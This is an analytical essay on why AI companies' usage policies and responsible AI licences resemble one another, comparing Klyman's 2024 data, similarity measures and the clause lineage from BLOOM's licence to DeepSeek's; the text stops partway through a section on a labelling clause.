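# How AI companies' usage policies spread and converge

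## What a usage policy is and why companies' policies might grow alike

A usage policy is a set of binding rules on what people may do with an AI model or service. OpenAI uses that name, while many other companies call theirs an acceptable use policy. Most of the policy is a list of use restrictions, each of which forbids or limits one kind of use, such as writing malware, impersonating a real person or giving legal advice without a lawyer's review. The policy also gives the company grounds to act against users who break the rules, for instance by limiting their queries or closing their accounts. Libraries, schools, employers and cloud providers had such policies before generative AI. Public libraries with 3D printers are a fairly close parallel. A printer, like a language model, can make almost anything, so some libraries forbid patrons from printing untraceable guns.

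Usage policies from different AI companies often share clauses, and some share whole paragraphs. This may be because the industry is settling on sensible rules or because companies are copying whatever looks respectable, but there are other possible causes.

### Where companies put the rules

Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and recorded what kind of document each was in. Fifteen developers put their restrictions in the terms of service, the general contract that customers accept when they sign up. Ten, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had a standalone page. The other five put their restrictions in a model's licence.

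A usage policy on a standalone page has legal force only because a contract, usually the terms of service, refers to it. Users must accept those terms before they get access and follow them afterwards, but Pandit (2026) points out in *Terms of (Ab)Use* that people do not understand such terms well.

Developers use the licence route for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. All five developers who used it in Klyman's table release their weights. Someone who runs a model on their own hardware has no account for the developer to close, so the developer attaches conditions to the permission to copy and use the model. A responsible AI licence, or RAIL, is one such licence, and it allows free use subject to a list of restrictions.

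Open-weight developers still handle usage policies differently. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), Meta makes its policy for Llama 4 part of the model's licence, and a breach can end the licence. Alibaba releases its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without use restrictions, and has a separate usage policy that the model cards do not mention. A developer who downloads Qwen could easily miss that policy, and it is doubtful that the policy binds them.

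One company can also have several policies. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) separates platform-wide policies, which cover all of a company's products, from model-specific ones, and uses 16 documents to cover nine developers. DeepSeek, for example, has terms for its online services and a separate list of restrictions in its model licence. Comparing one company's chatbot terms with another's model licence will show differences that come more from the type of document than from the companies.

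### Documents that cover similar ground

A model card is a fact sheet that a developer publishes alongside a model. It often lists out-of-scope uses, which can look just like use restrictions. But a user who ignores the card breaks no agreement, because it is not a contract and licences and terms of service generally do not refer to it.

Companies also write rules for the model's own behaviour. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a study of harmful persuasion by language models, names Google's policy guidelines for Gemini, Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. For example, the usage policy prohibits users from asking for a phishing email, and under the behaviour rules the model should decline to write one. Behaviour rules usually cover more than usage policies do. Many developers train their models to be polite, but none of them bans users from generating rude replies.

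The two kinds of rules are connected in training. OpenAI reported reducing the amount of material in GPT-4's training data that violated its usage policies. Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 refused harmless prompts because it misclassified them as violations. So the scope of a usage policy can have technical consequences, at least at a company that trains its own models.

Frameworks for catastrophic risk bind the company instead of the user. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In these frameworks, a company describes dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with biological weapons, and the safeguards it plans to have in place once a model reaches them. A usage policy may also prohibit uses related to biological weapons, but a company can publish that rule without testing its model.

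Developers also sell through cloud providers and other partners under private contracts, often with custom terms. Klyman found it unclear how much those terms change the published restrictions.

### DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field come to resemble each other, a process they called institutional isomorphism. One of their cases was WNET, a public television station in New York. *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) recounts how the station lost much of its government funding, brought in consultants, took their advice to put its small independent departments under central control, and ended up looking like any other broadcaster.

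Forty years later, Powell (2023) condensed the theory into a short chain of conditions in *The Iron Cage Revisited*. If competition is fierce and eliminates poor performers, organisations in the same niche will grow alike for that reason alone. If not, they may still grow alike if they belong to a well-structured field and at least one further condition holds: they share sources of regulation (coercive pressure), success is ambiguous or unpredictable (mimetic pressure), or professions are active in them or certification applies (normative pressure).

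The theory seems to fit usage policies well. Presumably few customers choose a model for its list of forbidden uses, so competition does little to eliminate bad lists. It is also very hard to tell whether a policy succeeds, since nobody can count the frauds that a clause prevented.

Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on. The clearest example in AI comes from China, where Baidu and DeepSeek both forbid users to generate content that subverts state power or undermines national unity. Klyman observes in a shorter post, also titled *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, that these clauses directly parallel official guidance on generative AI. A supplier can apply the same kind of pressure through a pass-through clause, a contract term that requires a customer to impose the supplier's restrictions on the customer's own users.

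Mimetic pressure leads a company that does not know what works to copy one that seems to know. DeepSeek's model licence is a plausible case. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* compares licences and shows restrictions on personal data, automated decisions, exploitation and discrimination in both DeepSeek's licence and the earlier RAIL licence of the image model Stable Diffusion. DeepSeek trained its own language models, so no image model's licence obliged it to adopt these restrictions.

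Imitation is easy to overcount, though. Klyman mentions more than 3,000 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that use Meta's Llama 2 licence. But anyone who modifies Llama 2 and redistributes the result has to pass on Meta's licence, so many of these models' developers probably had no choice.

Normative pressure works through shared professional standards, which people learn in training and carry from job to job. In 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs jointly published best practices for deploying language models. They recommended that organisations publish usage guidelines prohibiting material harm, and gave spam, fraud and astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign) as examples. A lawyer drafting a policy at a fourth company could reasonably treat this advice as the industry standard.

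Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, argues that each of these pressures can also make organisations differ, depending on conditions. For example, a powerful actor may not want others to resemble it, or may lack the local support to make them do so. In AI, the simplest example is that companies answer to different governments. Chinese guidance makes Chinese companies' policies resemble each other but differ from American ones.

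### Other reasons for likeness

Diffusion is the spread of text or ideas from one organisation to another. It can make policies alike, but likeness alone does not prove that diffusion occurred. Boxenbaum and Jonsson note in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that many empirical studies reversed the causal link and treated isomorphism as the cause of diffusion. Policies can also become similar in several ways that involve little or no imitation of the kind DiMaggio and Powell had in mind.

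Companies' policies may grow alike because the companies face the same laws. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) found that companies gave fairly similar examples of "high-stakes" uses. OpenAI's list of areas where automated decisions need human review includes critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit, insurance, migration and law enforcement. Most of these also appear in Annex III of the EU AI Act, which lists the uses the law treats as high-risk, so companies could have arrived at similar lists by drawing on the Act rather than copying each other.

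Companies may also have found the same risks independently. Any company with a model that writes fluent text soon has to deal with spammers and fraudsters. Similarly, *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (2025) notes that forums on one platform share its software, external policies and technology, which alone could give them similar rules. The paper also mentions selection, in which organisations in a field can look alike because the ones that differed have failed.

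A startup that pays a lawyer by the hour also has good reason to begin with someone else's policy, because doing so saves legal fees. Beckert argues more generally that imitation avoids at least some of the cost of learning how to design new rules. This motive is hard to tell from mimetic pressure, because both lead to copied text. Under mimetic pressure, a company copies because it doesn't know what a good policy would contain, whereas a company saving fees would copy even if it knew exactly.

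A newer possibility is that companies use AI to draft their policies. *Technohybridism* (2026) argues that organisations increasingly draw on the same few models, so the wording they start from may be alike. The argument is theoretical and is not about usage policies, but it makes similar phrasing weaker evidence of copying in any policy written in the last few years.

These explanations do not all predict the same kind of similarity. If companies discover a risk independently, their policies should cover the same topic in different words. A shared law can lead to matching wording, but only where the law itself contains that wording. Text reuse, meaning the same wording in two documents, is therefore much stronger evidence of copying than overlap in topics, provided that the wording did not come from the law or a common template.

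### Rules as a source of legitimacy

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, gave what is still the standard explanation of why a company would want a policy it has no great wish to enforce. They separated an organisation's formal structure (its departments, programmes and written policies) from its day-to-day work. They argued that much of this structure exists because society regards it as proper, rather than to coordinate the work, as was usually assumed. An organisation with the expected structures looks responsible, attracts support and can defend itself against a charge of negligence if something goes wrong.

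They called these taken-for-granted beliefs about proper organisation "myths", without meaning that the beliefs are false. Their most useful example here is signs and rules against smoking, which protect an organisation from charges of negligence "regardless of their enforcement". They wrote that the parts for such structures are available ready-made and take only a little energy to assemble. A published usage policy fits that description rather well.

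Western rules on usage policies, as Klyman described them in 2024, asked for little more than disclosure. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose whatever usage policy applies. The voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies included a promise to report "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". Neither text required companies to enforce a policy or to restrict any particular use. China's 2023 measures went further and required providers to act against illegal use through warnings, limits on functions or suspension. If Meyer and Rowan are right, purely formal compliance should be common where companies must have a policy but don't have to act on it.

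Meyer and Rowan also thought that big organisations shape the rules that they and others later have to follow. Their example was carmakers, who try to influence the legal and public standards for cars. The 2022 best practices are somewhat similar, since three companies that sold language models were telling the whole field what a responsible seller does.

Even a policy adopted for appearances can do some good. A No Smoking sign is a legal precaution, but it is also meant to stop people smoking, and some people put out their cigarettes when they see one. Klyman makes the same point about use restrictions, arguing that most users are not bad actors and that many may follow a clear rule even if nobody enforces it.

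### Two kinds of decoupling

Decoupling is organisation theorists' term for the gap between formal structure and actual work. Westphal and Zajac studied a clear case of it in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*. Large American corporations, under pressure to show control over their managers, announced programmes to buy back their own shares, and some then did not carry them out.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this policy–practice decoupling and distinguish it from means–ends decoupling, in which an organisation carries out its policy but its actions have no clear connection to the intended result. They consider means–ends decoupling the more common and more consequential form today, because outside pressure increasingly forces organisations to do what their policies promise, even where nobody can tell whether it helps. The organisation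 then grows more complicated, reforms itself constantly and often diverts resources from its core goals.

Suppose a company forbids the use of its model for romance scams. If it never looks for scammers, its practice doesn't match its policy. Now suppose it runs classifiers, employs reviewers and closes thousands of accounts, but the scammers switch to an open-weight model and carry on. The company has then enforced its policy without reducing the number of victims.

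The two gaps can look identical from outside a company. *It's the Thought that Counts* found in 2025 that many frontier models would attempt harmful persuasion when simply asked, although the leading companies' published rules all prohibited it. This could happen because a company never tried to train the behaviour out, or because it tried and failed.

A gap between policy and practice doesn't have to be deliberate, either. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressures departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. When local units responded without coordination from the centre, the gap was sometimes intended and sometimes arose without anyone planning it. An unintended gap could easily develop at an AI company where lawyers write the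 policy and another team runs the abuse filters.

### When a policy is evidence of care

Outsiders cannot directly observe how careful a company is, so they look for signs. Signalling is the use of a visible act to show a hidden quality. In the economist Michael Spence's standard 1973 account, the act is informative only if it is harder for those who lack the quality. Let *V* be what a company gains when outsiders believe it is careful, *c* the burden of the act for a careful company, and *d* the burden for a careless one. When *c* < *V* < *d*, the act is worth doing only for the careful company, so it separates the two. When the act is publishing copied text, *c* and *d* are both close to zero, so both kinds of company publish.

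A usage policy is weak evidence that a company is careful if careless companies publish one almost as often. As a hypothetical example, suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that 95% of careful companies and 90% of careless ones publish a policy. Seeing a policy should raise the observer's estimate that the company is careful from 50% to about 51%. If 60% of careful companies but only 10% of careless ones publish detailed enforcement records, seeing those records should raise the estimate to about 86%.

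In the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Klyman cites, all ten leading developers disclosed which uses they permitted and prohibited. Only three disclosed how they enforced these rules, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. When every company has a usage policy, having one doesn't distinguish a company from the others, though lacking one might.

A clause that turns away paying customers costs a company little revenue if it meant to refuse them anyway, and much more if it did not. That cost shrinks if the company can make private exceptions. Klyman notes that weapons manufacturers, for example, might negotiate permissive contracts with a developer while the public still assumes that the published ban applies to everyone.

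### Observations that would separate the explanations

Shared errors are the best evidence of copying. Scholars have long used them to work out which manuscripts descend from which, and the same reasoning applies to policies. If two policies contain the same misspelling, broken cross-reference or odd phrase, it is very unlikely to be because both companies were responding to the same law or risk. Both may still have drawn on a third document, such as a law firm's template. Shared errors also don't show why a company copied, since a startup that wanted to look respectable would reproduce the same typo as one that wanted to save on legal fees.

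Dated versions of policies help establish the order of events. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) covers 74 past versions of privacy policies from 11 companies in five countries, and relates 3,463 sentence-level edits to new technology and new regulation. The same method, applied to usage policies, should show fairly distinct patterns for different causes of change. If a law is the cause, the companies subject to it should change their policies around the date it takes effect, and others should not. If companies are imitating each other, one company's wording should appear first and then in other companies' policies, at intervals that match no legal deadline. After a public scandal, several companies might change their policies within weeks, each in its own words. Mixed cases will be harder to interpret, because a large company may rewrite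 its policy for a coming law and smaller ones may then copy that policy without reading the law.

Clauses that do not fit the product suggest that nobody thought hard about the text. For example, a licence for downloadable weights might include a clause on suspending the user's account, though the company might also be keeping that clause for a hosted service it plans to launch. A local addition, a clause that a company adds to suit its own law, market or product, suggests that someone did think about the text. ElevenLabs and AI21 Labs evidently both considered how people would misuse their particular products. ElevenLabs, which makes audio models, forbids users to trick people into revealing passwords, an obvious worry when a product can clone voices. AI21 Labs barred customers from automatically posting its model's output to any public site where more than 100 people might see it.

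Spending and staffing help show whether a policy is more than a text. Reviewers, abuse-detection systems and an appeals process are ongoing expenses, and a company that wanted only the appearance of a policy would have little reason to pay for them. Higher spending isn't necessarily better for users, because strict enforcement may require close monitoring of what they type and can lead to more refusals of harmless requests. Spending is also weak evidence against means–ends decoupling, since a company can employ a large enforcement team and still prevent very little. To check for that, outsiders would need figures on outcomes, such as how many banned users come back under new accounts.

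## Thirty companies' policies compared in 2024

In April 2024, when GPT-4 and Claude 3 were current models, Klyman recorded what 30 developers' usage policies prohibited and scored how similar each pair of policies was. His record of who banned what is a useful baseline for judging whether policies are becoming more alike. The similarity scores need to be interpreted with more care because they depend heavily on how long each company's list of prohibitions is.

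### How Klyman found and coded the policies

He began with a Stanford database that covers more than 75 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators. For each developer, he first checked the terms of service and used any content restrictions that plausibly covered the company's models. If there were none, he checked the licence of the developer's flagship model, and then any separate document, such as a page of usage guidelines, that the terms or licence made binding.

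This gives one policy per developer, even where a company has several. DeepSeek's entry comes from its terms of use, not its model licence. Mistral's comes from the terms for its hosted services, although anyone could download its Mixtral 8x7B model under Apache 2.0 with no use restrictions. The method also leaves out developers that had no policy, and Klyman notes that there were many. His data can therefore show how similar existing policies were, but not how quickly developers adopted them.

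Klyman then read every line of every policy twice. He first listed each distinct kind of forbidden use, then went back with the full list and marked each policy 1 or 0 for each kind, producing a table of 127 categories by 30 developers. He ignored differences in the verbs, so "generating, promoting, or further distributing spam" counts as spam. Otherwise, he gave a policy a 1 only if its language was nearly identical to the category's. He acknowledges in his shorter post that this misses many similar bans in slightly different words. A match in his table is therefore stronger evidence of shared vocabulary than a shared topic would be, but it does not show that two policies share a sentence.

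Hand coding also makes the counts somewhat inexact, so a difference of one or two bans between companies means very little. The description of Klyman's dataset gives 128 categories instead of 127 and calls the tagging non-exhaustive. The post names six developers that ban weapons content, and the paper adds a seventh, Amazon.

### What the companies banned

The lists varied enormously in length.

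| | Most bans | Fewest bans named |
|---|---|---|
| Closed developers (weights not released) | Anthropic 69, Cohere 46, OpenAI 46 | Reka 15, Writer 14, Perplexity 12 |
| Open-weight developers | Meta 44, Stability AI 44, Mistral 38 | 01.ai 11, Together 7, TII 6 |

TII is the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in the United Arab Emirates that makes the Falcon models. A policy that names few prohibited categories isn't necessarily weak, because all 30 policies forbade illegal content, and more than 40 of the 127 categories concern things that may be illegal anyway.

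Misinformation and harassment were the most common specific bans, each appearing in 26 policies. Privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children followed with 21 each. Klyman takes misinformation's rank above child sexual abuse material as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. That may be right, but the ranking could also reflect differences in the law. Child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere, so a general ban on illegal content already covers it. Most misinformation is lawful in the United States, where 19 of the 30 developers had their headquarters, so a company that wants to ban it has to name it.

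Clauses protecting developers from rivals were about as common as clauses protecting children. Twenty-two of the 30 policies had them. Six explicitly banned training other models on the developer's outputs, and another 16 banned using the model to build a competing service. These clauses have an obvious commercial purpose, and a company would want them whether or not its peers had them.

The policies agreed much less on content that is usually legal. Nine banned political uses such as campaigning or lobbying, eight restricted medical advice, seven banned weapons content and only four named eating disorders. All nine bans on political uses came from startups, while Amazon, Google and Meta had none. If companies were mainly imitating the biggest ones, the startups would probably have left out the ban too.

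### Why open-weight developers listed more bans

Open-weight developers listed 24.5 bans on average and closed developers 20, even though open-weight developers can do little to enforce theirs. Klyman suggests three reasons. Open-weight developers often use responsible AI licences, which include a sizeable standard list of bans. Many open-weight developers had no policy and were left out of the average, whereas the closed group included small firms with short policies and no large legal team. Finally, including a ban has fewer drawbacks for a developer that cannot enforce it against individuals.

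The gap may be due to chance. The standard deviation was 15.1 for the 18 closed developers and 13.5 for the 12 open-weight ones, so the difference of 4.5 between their averages is smaller than its standard error of about 5.3. The gap also depends on Meta, Stability AI and Mistral. Without them, the other nine open-weight developers average about 19 bans, slightly below the closed average. Standard licences are a poor explanation for those three, because each had its own policy.

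Even if the averages were equal, a long list of banned uses would be a particularly weak sign of care from an open-weight developer. A closed company that bans medical advice has to decide what to do about customers who ask for it, and may lose some of them. Meta could add the same ban to the Llama licence and never have to act on it, though a corporate user with cautious lawyers might still obey.

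### The similarity scores and what they measure

Klyman compared each pair of policies with the simple matching coefficient, which is the share of categories on which the two agree. Let *a* be the number of categories that both policies ban, *b* the number that only one bans, *c* the number that only the other bans, and *d* the number that neither bans. The coefficient is

(*a* + *d*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*)

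and the bottom line is always 127.

He found that the policies of BigCode, BigScience and Databricks were highly similar, scoring above 0.9 with one another. (BigCode and BigScience are international research coalitions that released open-weight models.) He also describes the policies of Baidu and DeepSeek as highly similar, as well as those of Reka, TII and Together. The policies of Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI were among the least similar to others, each scoring 0.7 or less with those of at least 15 other developers.

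Klyman points out that the companies in that last group also had some of the longest lists, and *d* explains the connection. TII bans six things and Together bans seven. If they had no bans in common, they would differ on 13 categories and agree on the other 114, which neither mentions, for a score of 0.90. Anthropic has 69 bans and OpenAI has 46. If Anthropic's list contained all of OpenAI's, the two would differ on Anthropic's 23 additional bans and agree on the other 104 categories, for a score of 0.82. Two policies with no bans in common would therefore score as more alike than two policies where one includes every ban in the other.

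Lists of bans chosen at random would show the same pattern, with lists of six and seven bans scoring about 0.90 on average and lists of 69 and 46 scoring about 0.49. *A comparison of 71 binary similarity coefficients* calls this a size effect, in which groupings become "overly sensitive to the relative frequencies of 1s in the data".

Jaccard similarity avoids the problem by dropping *d*. It divides the number of shared bans by the number of bans in either list, *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*), so two policies with no common ban score 0 whatever their length. The published totals don't show how many bans each pair shares, but they set limits on that number.

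| Pair (length of each list) | Simple matching if no ban is shared | Simple matching if the longer list contains the shorter | Jaccard if the longer list contains the shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| TII (6), Together (7) | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Reka (15), TII (6) | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Reka (15), Together (7) | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Perplexity (12), OpenAI (46) | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| Anthropic (69), OpenAI (46) | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

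Reka, TII and Together no longer form a group when similarity is measured by Jaccard instead of simple matching. Even if Reka's list contained everything in the other two, its Jaccard similarity with either would be below 0.5. TII and Together could still be close, but if they shared only one ban, they would score above 0.9 on simple matching and only 0.08 on Jaccard. The two are grouped mainly because both list so few bans.

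BigCode, BigScience and Databricks probably do ban many of the same things. The published average implies that the six open-weight developers in the middle of the range, which include these three, had about 24 bans each. Two lists of 24 that agree on more than 90% of categories can differ on at most 12, so they must share at least 18 bans, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 or more. More directly, Klyman notes that all three draw on responsible AI licences with identical or near-identical terms.

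The similarity between Baidu's and DeepSeek's policies is likely to hold as well, unless Baidu's list is very short. Both include clauses on state power and national unity, which companies outside China had no reason to include.

Some companies rated as dissimilar may still have shared many bans. Anthropic and Meta scored below 0.6, which means they disagreed on at least 51 categories, but they could still have shared up to 31 of Meta's 44 bans. Klyman used such scores to argue that Amazon Web Services, which sold access to models from Anthropic, Meta and several others, would have to enforce substantially different policies. His argument holds because a cloud provider has to deal with every category on which its suppliers disagree, however many they agree on. Anthropic and Meta's low score is much weaker evidence that they wrote their policies independently.

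Jaccard can also understate copying when one policy is much shorter than the other. Klyman mentions in a note that closed developers drew on each other's policies, and that many used language similar to OpenAI's, which was among the first. If Perplexity had taken all 12 of its bans from OpenAI, it would still score only 0.26 on Jaccard, which also counts the 34 OpenAI bans it didn't take. The Simpson coefficient, which *Band-based similarity indices for gene expression classification and clustering* describes alongside the other two, divides the number of shared items by the length of the shorter list and would give 1. That suits a startup that borrows part of a long policy, but very short lists can score near 1 by chance. TII, for example, forbids harming minors, spreading disinformation and harassing people, and most long policies include all three bans.

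The three measures also don't account for how rare a ban is. If two of the 30 policies are picked at random, there is about a 75% chance that both ban misinformation and about a 5% chance that both ban weapons content. Meta and Mistral both banned weapons content and eating-disorder content, and both limited their sexual-content bans to prostitution and sexual violence. That combination is a better reason to compare their wording than a dozen shared bans on things like spam and harassment would be, though both companies could have taken it from a third document.

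### Company policies beside government rules

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, which Klyman co-wrote, put company policies and government rules into one scheme. It covers 16 company documents, which the researchers reduced to 13 sets by combining some from the same company. It also covers eight government documents: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and AI Act, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and five Chinese regulations and standards. The researchers went through each document line by line, without using language models, and merged different phrasings of the same risk. They ended up with 314 specific risks, which they grouped into 45 categories, then 16, then four.

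The figure of 314 risks is less precise than it sounds. The researchers produced 72 privacy risks by pairing each violation on one list with each kind of sensitive data on another, and 60 more by pairing discriminatory acts with protected characteristics. Together these make up 42% of the total. The 45 broader categories are a safer basis for comparison.

All 13 sets covered four of those categories: unauthorised privacy violations, types of sensitive data, harassment and other unlawful activity. Twelve covered child sexual abuse, monetised sexual content and the celebration of suffering. The researchers had picked companies with detailed policies and left out Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and 01.ai because theirs were too general. This may explain why the 13 sets seem to agree more than the policies in Klyman's table, where only 21 of 30 named harm to children.

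Companies also agree less on the specific risks within each category. Harassment breaks into 11 specific risks, such as threats, trolling and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), and no company named more than six. In the category of celebrating suffering, Cohere forbade belittling victims, Mistral forbade denying well-documented events such as the Holocaust, and DeepSeek and Baidu forbade whitewashing wars of aggression. These companies evidently had different histories in mind when they addressed the same general problem.

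Two documents from one company could differ as much as documents from different companies. DeepSeek's platform terms covered nearly all of the 17 content-safety categories, while its model licence detailed only five. Meta's licence for Llama, by contrast, was more detailed than the terms for its own chatbot. Google used the same language for security and operational risks in both kinds of document.

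Chinese law had the clearest effect. The policies of DeepSeek and Baidu each covered more than 90% of the 20 risk categories in China's 2023 measures on generative AI, and these were the only two companies to cover disruption of social order, unfair market practices, fraudulent schemes and offensive language. Most of the American executive order's requirements were voluntary for companies. The order warned against using AI to worsen jobs or monitor workers unduly, but no company's policy mentioned this. Both results are consistent with legal coercion shaping company policies, although the worker clause was only months old and is harder to turn into a rule for individual users.

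Taken together, the companies covered more kinds of risk than the governments did. The binding parts of the AI Act accounted for seven of the 45 categories. But the eight government documents were almost all about AI or data. They did not include the ordinary criminal law on fraud, threats or child abuse, which gives companies many reasons to ban uses even without an AI statute. The comparison therefore doesn't necessarily mean that companies went well beyond the law.

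### Newer counts

Later comparisons cover fewer companies and use broader categories. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* checked the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, as they stood in November 2025, against 15 categories. Anthropic covered all 15, OpenAI 13, Google 10, DeepSeek 8 and xAI 7. All five addressed illegal activity, violence and hate, child safety, and abuse of the platform. Only Anthropic and OpenAI banned weapons development.

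Both similarity measures can be calculated from that table. Anthropic and OpenAI were the closest pair, at 0.87 on both measures. On simple matching, DeepSeek and xAI scored 0.67, the same as Anthropic and Google. On Jaccard, DeepSeek and xAI scored 0.50, while Anthropic and Google again scored 0.67. So the bias towards short lists remains, but it is much weaker with 15 common headings than with 127 mostly uncommon ones.

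Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies appear close partly because of the method. The researchers began with Anthropic's terms, which were the most comprehensive, and took their headings from Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that organised its rules differently would tend to look less similar. Under Klyman's finer categories, the same two companies could have had a Jaccard similarity of at most 0.67. Klyman's work was a year and a half earlier, but the size of the categories alone could account for the difference.

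Even broader categories make the policies look alike. In August 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* compared the policies for Llama 4, Gemma, DeepSeek, Qwen and Stable Diffusion, and all five restricted harm or infringement, breaches of law, and deceit or misinformation. They differed only in what the paper's table lists under "others", such as military use for DeepSeek and the protection of minors for Qwen. These newer counts can't show whether policies have converged since 2024, because none of them applies Klyman's categories to the same companies again.

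### One short policy, two years on

The *Acceptable use policy* of Writer, an American company that sells AI tools to businesses, had 17 bulleted rules in March 2024. By June 2026 it had 31, plus seven categories of high-risk use that customers may pursue only with human oversight and other safeguards. Klyman's count of 14 bans comes from a section of Writer's terms and conditions, which is a separate document, so it is not a baseline for these numbers.

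Much of the growth came from European law. Seven of the new prohibitions match practices that the EU AI Act bans, including subliminal manipulation, social scoring, predicting crime from personality traits, and building facial recognition databases from internet or CCTV images. The high-risk section closely follows the Act's list, even including the sorting of emergency calls. Other additions, such as weapons, gambling and payday lending, have no obvious source in the Act.

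The older text had a different origin. In 2024 Writer restricted "legal, medical/health or financial advice without review by a qualified professional". OpenAI's policy of January 2024, as AIR 2024 quotes it, used the same words apart from a comma and the word "tailored". Two lawyers are unlikely to choose "medical/health" independently, even if they share the same worry about unqualified advice. Writer's later version still contains the phrase.

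Writer's 2024 policy contained an apparent mistake. It told customers not to misrepresent to people "that they are interacting with an AI system rather than a human". Read literally, this forbids passing off a human as a machine, when the usual worry is the opposite. Writer later changed "your end user or customers" to "a person (or persons)" in that clause but kept the reversal, apparently without noticing it.

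## Responsible AI licence clauses, from BLOOM to DeepSeek

BigScience, BigCode and Databricks, whose policies Klyman found highly similar, all drew on one list of use restrictions. BigScience wrote it in May 2022 for BLOOM, a multilingual language model that anyone could download. The developers of Stable Diffusion adopted most of the list that August, and DeepSeek adapted their version in 2023. The wording changed slightly at each step, so readers can often work out which version a company copied.

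### Where BLOOM's list came from

BigScience (2022) put the resources it had used to develop BLOOM under Apache 2.0 but wrote a new licence for the model itself. Anyone may copy, modify and redistribute BLOOM free of charge if they avoid 13 uses listed in an attachment. In the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the licence's designers say they based the restrictions on the project's ethical charter and on upcoming laws such as the EU AI Act.

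The licences took some of their wording directly from the EU's AI Act. One restriction forbids exploiting a group's vulnerabilities to "materially distort the behavior of a person pertaining to that group", a phrase that appears in British spelling in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act. Another bans discrimination based on "known or predicted personal or personality characteristics", which is how the proposal described social scoring. The EU later changed "pertaining to" to "belonging to", but the licences kept the draft wording.

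Other items resemble the standard text of American websites. Databricks's website terms, as archived by ConductAtlas, forbid "exploiting, harming, or attempting to exploit or harm minors in any way". BLOOM's clause on minors differs only by a comma. Such wording is common in website terms, so two AI policies that share it may have no connection with BLOOM or each other.

### How the list changed from 2022 to 2023

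After the release, people repeatedly asked whether they could redistribute BLOOM and modified versions of it. They could, but the term "RAIL" didn't make this clear. According to BigScience, this led to a new name, Open RAIL, for licences that allow free redistribution as long as the restrictions stay attached. The project also published a general licence for any AI model, dated 18 August 2022. In this version, BigScience (2022) changed "information" to "information and/or content" in several places to cover images as well as text, and added deepfakes as an example of impersonation.

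The licence for Stable Diffusion, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), followed four days later. It also has "information and/or content", so its drafters probably worked from the revised text or a shared draft. But they left out the clauses on impersonation and on labelling machine-generated content, which BigScience had just adapted for images. The omission is strange for an image generator, which can easily make deepfakes, and the licence doesn't explain it.

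BigCode wrote its version for models that generate code. According to the OECD's *Using BigCode Open & Responsible AI License* (2023), one aim was to address commercial companies' concerns about RAIL terms. BigCode added a ban on malware but narrowed many of the older clauses. BLOOM's licence forbids uses that discriminate by intent or effect, while BigCode's covers only intended discrimination. A company whose hiring tool discriminates by accident would breach BLOOM's discrimination clauses but not BigCode's.

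| Restriction | BLOOM, May 2022 | General licence, Aug 2022 | Stable Diffusion, Aug 2022 | BigCode, 2023 | DeepSeek, Oct 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the law | Yes | Same | Same | Same | Reworded |
| Exploiting minors | Yes | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Harmful false information | Yes | Extended to "content" | As general licence | As general licence | As general licence |
| Personal information | Yes | Same | Same | Only if meant to harm | Reworded |
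| Unlabelled machine output | Yes | Reworded | No | Only in public | No |
| Harassment | Yes | Same | Same | Only if intentional | Same |
| Impersonation | Yes | Only without consent | No | Only to deceive | No |
| Automated legal decisions | Yes | Same | Same | Only if unlabelled | Same |
| Discrimination by behaviour or personality | Yes | Same | Same | Only if intended | Same |
| Exploiting vulnerable groups | Yes | Same | Same | Only if intentional | Same |
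| Discrimination by protected characteristics | Yes | Same | Same | Only if intended | Same |
| Medical advice | Yes | Same | Same | Only as a substitute for professionals | No |
| Justice, policing and asylum | Yes | Same | Same | Only fully automated decisions | No |
| Malware | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Military use | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Content barred by regulators | No | No | No | No | Yes |
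| Total | 13 | 13 | 11 | 14 | 11 |

### The labelling clause and DBRX

BLOOM's licence forbids people to generate or spread text "without expressly and intelligibly disclaiming that the text is machine generated". To disclaim something is to deny it, so the clause literally requires users to deny that the text is machine generated, though the drafters presumably wanted users to disclose it. The general licence and BigCode's kept the mistake, and BigCode's repeated it in the clause on automated decisions.

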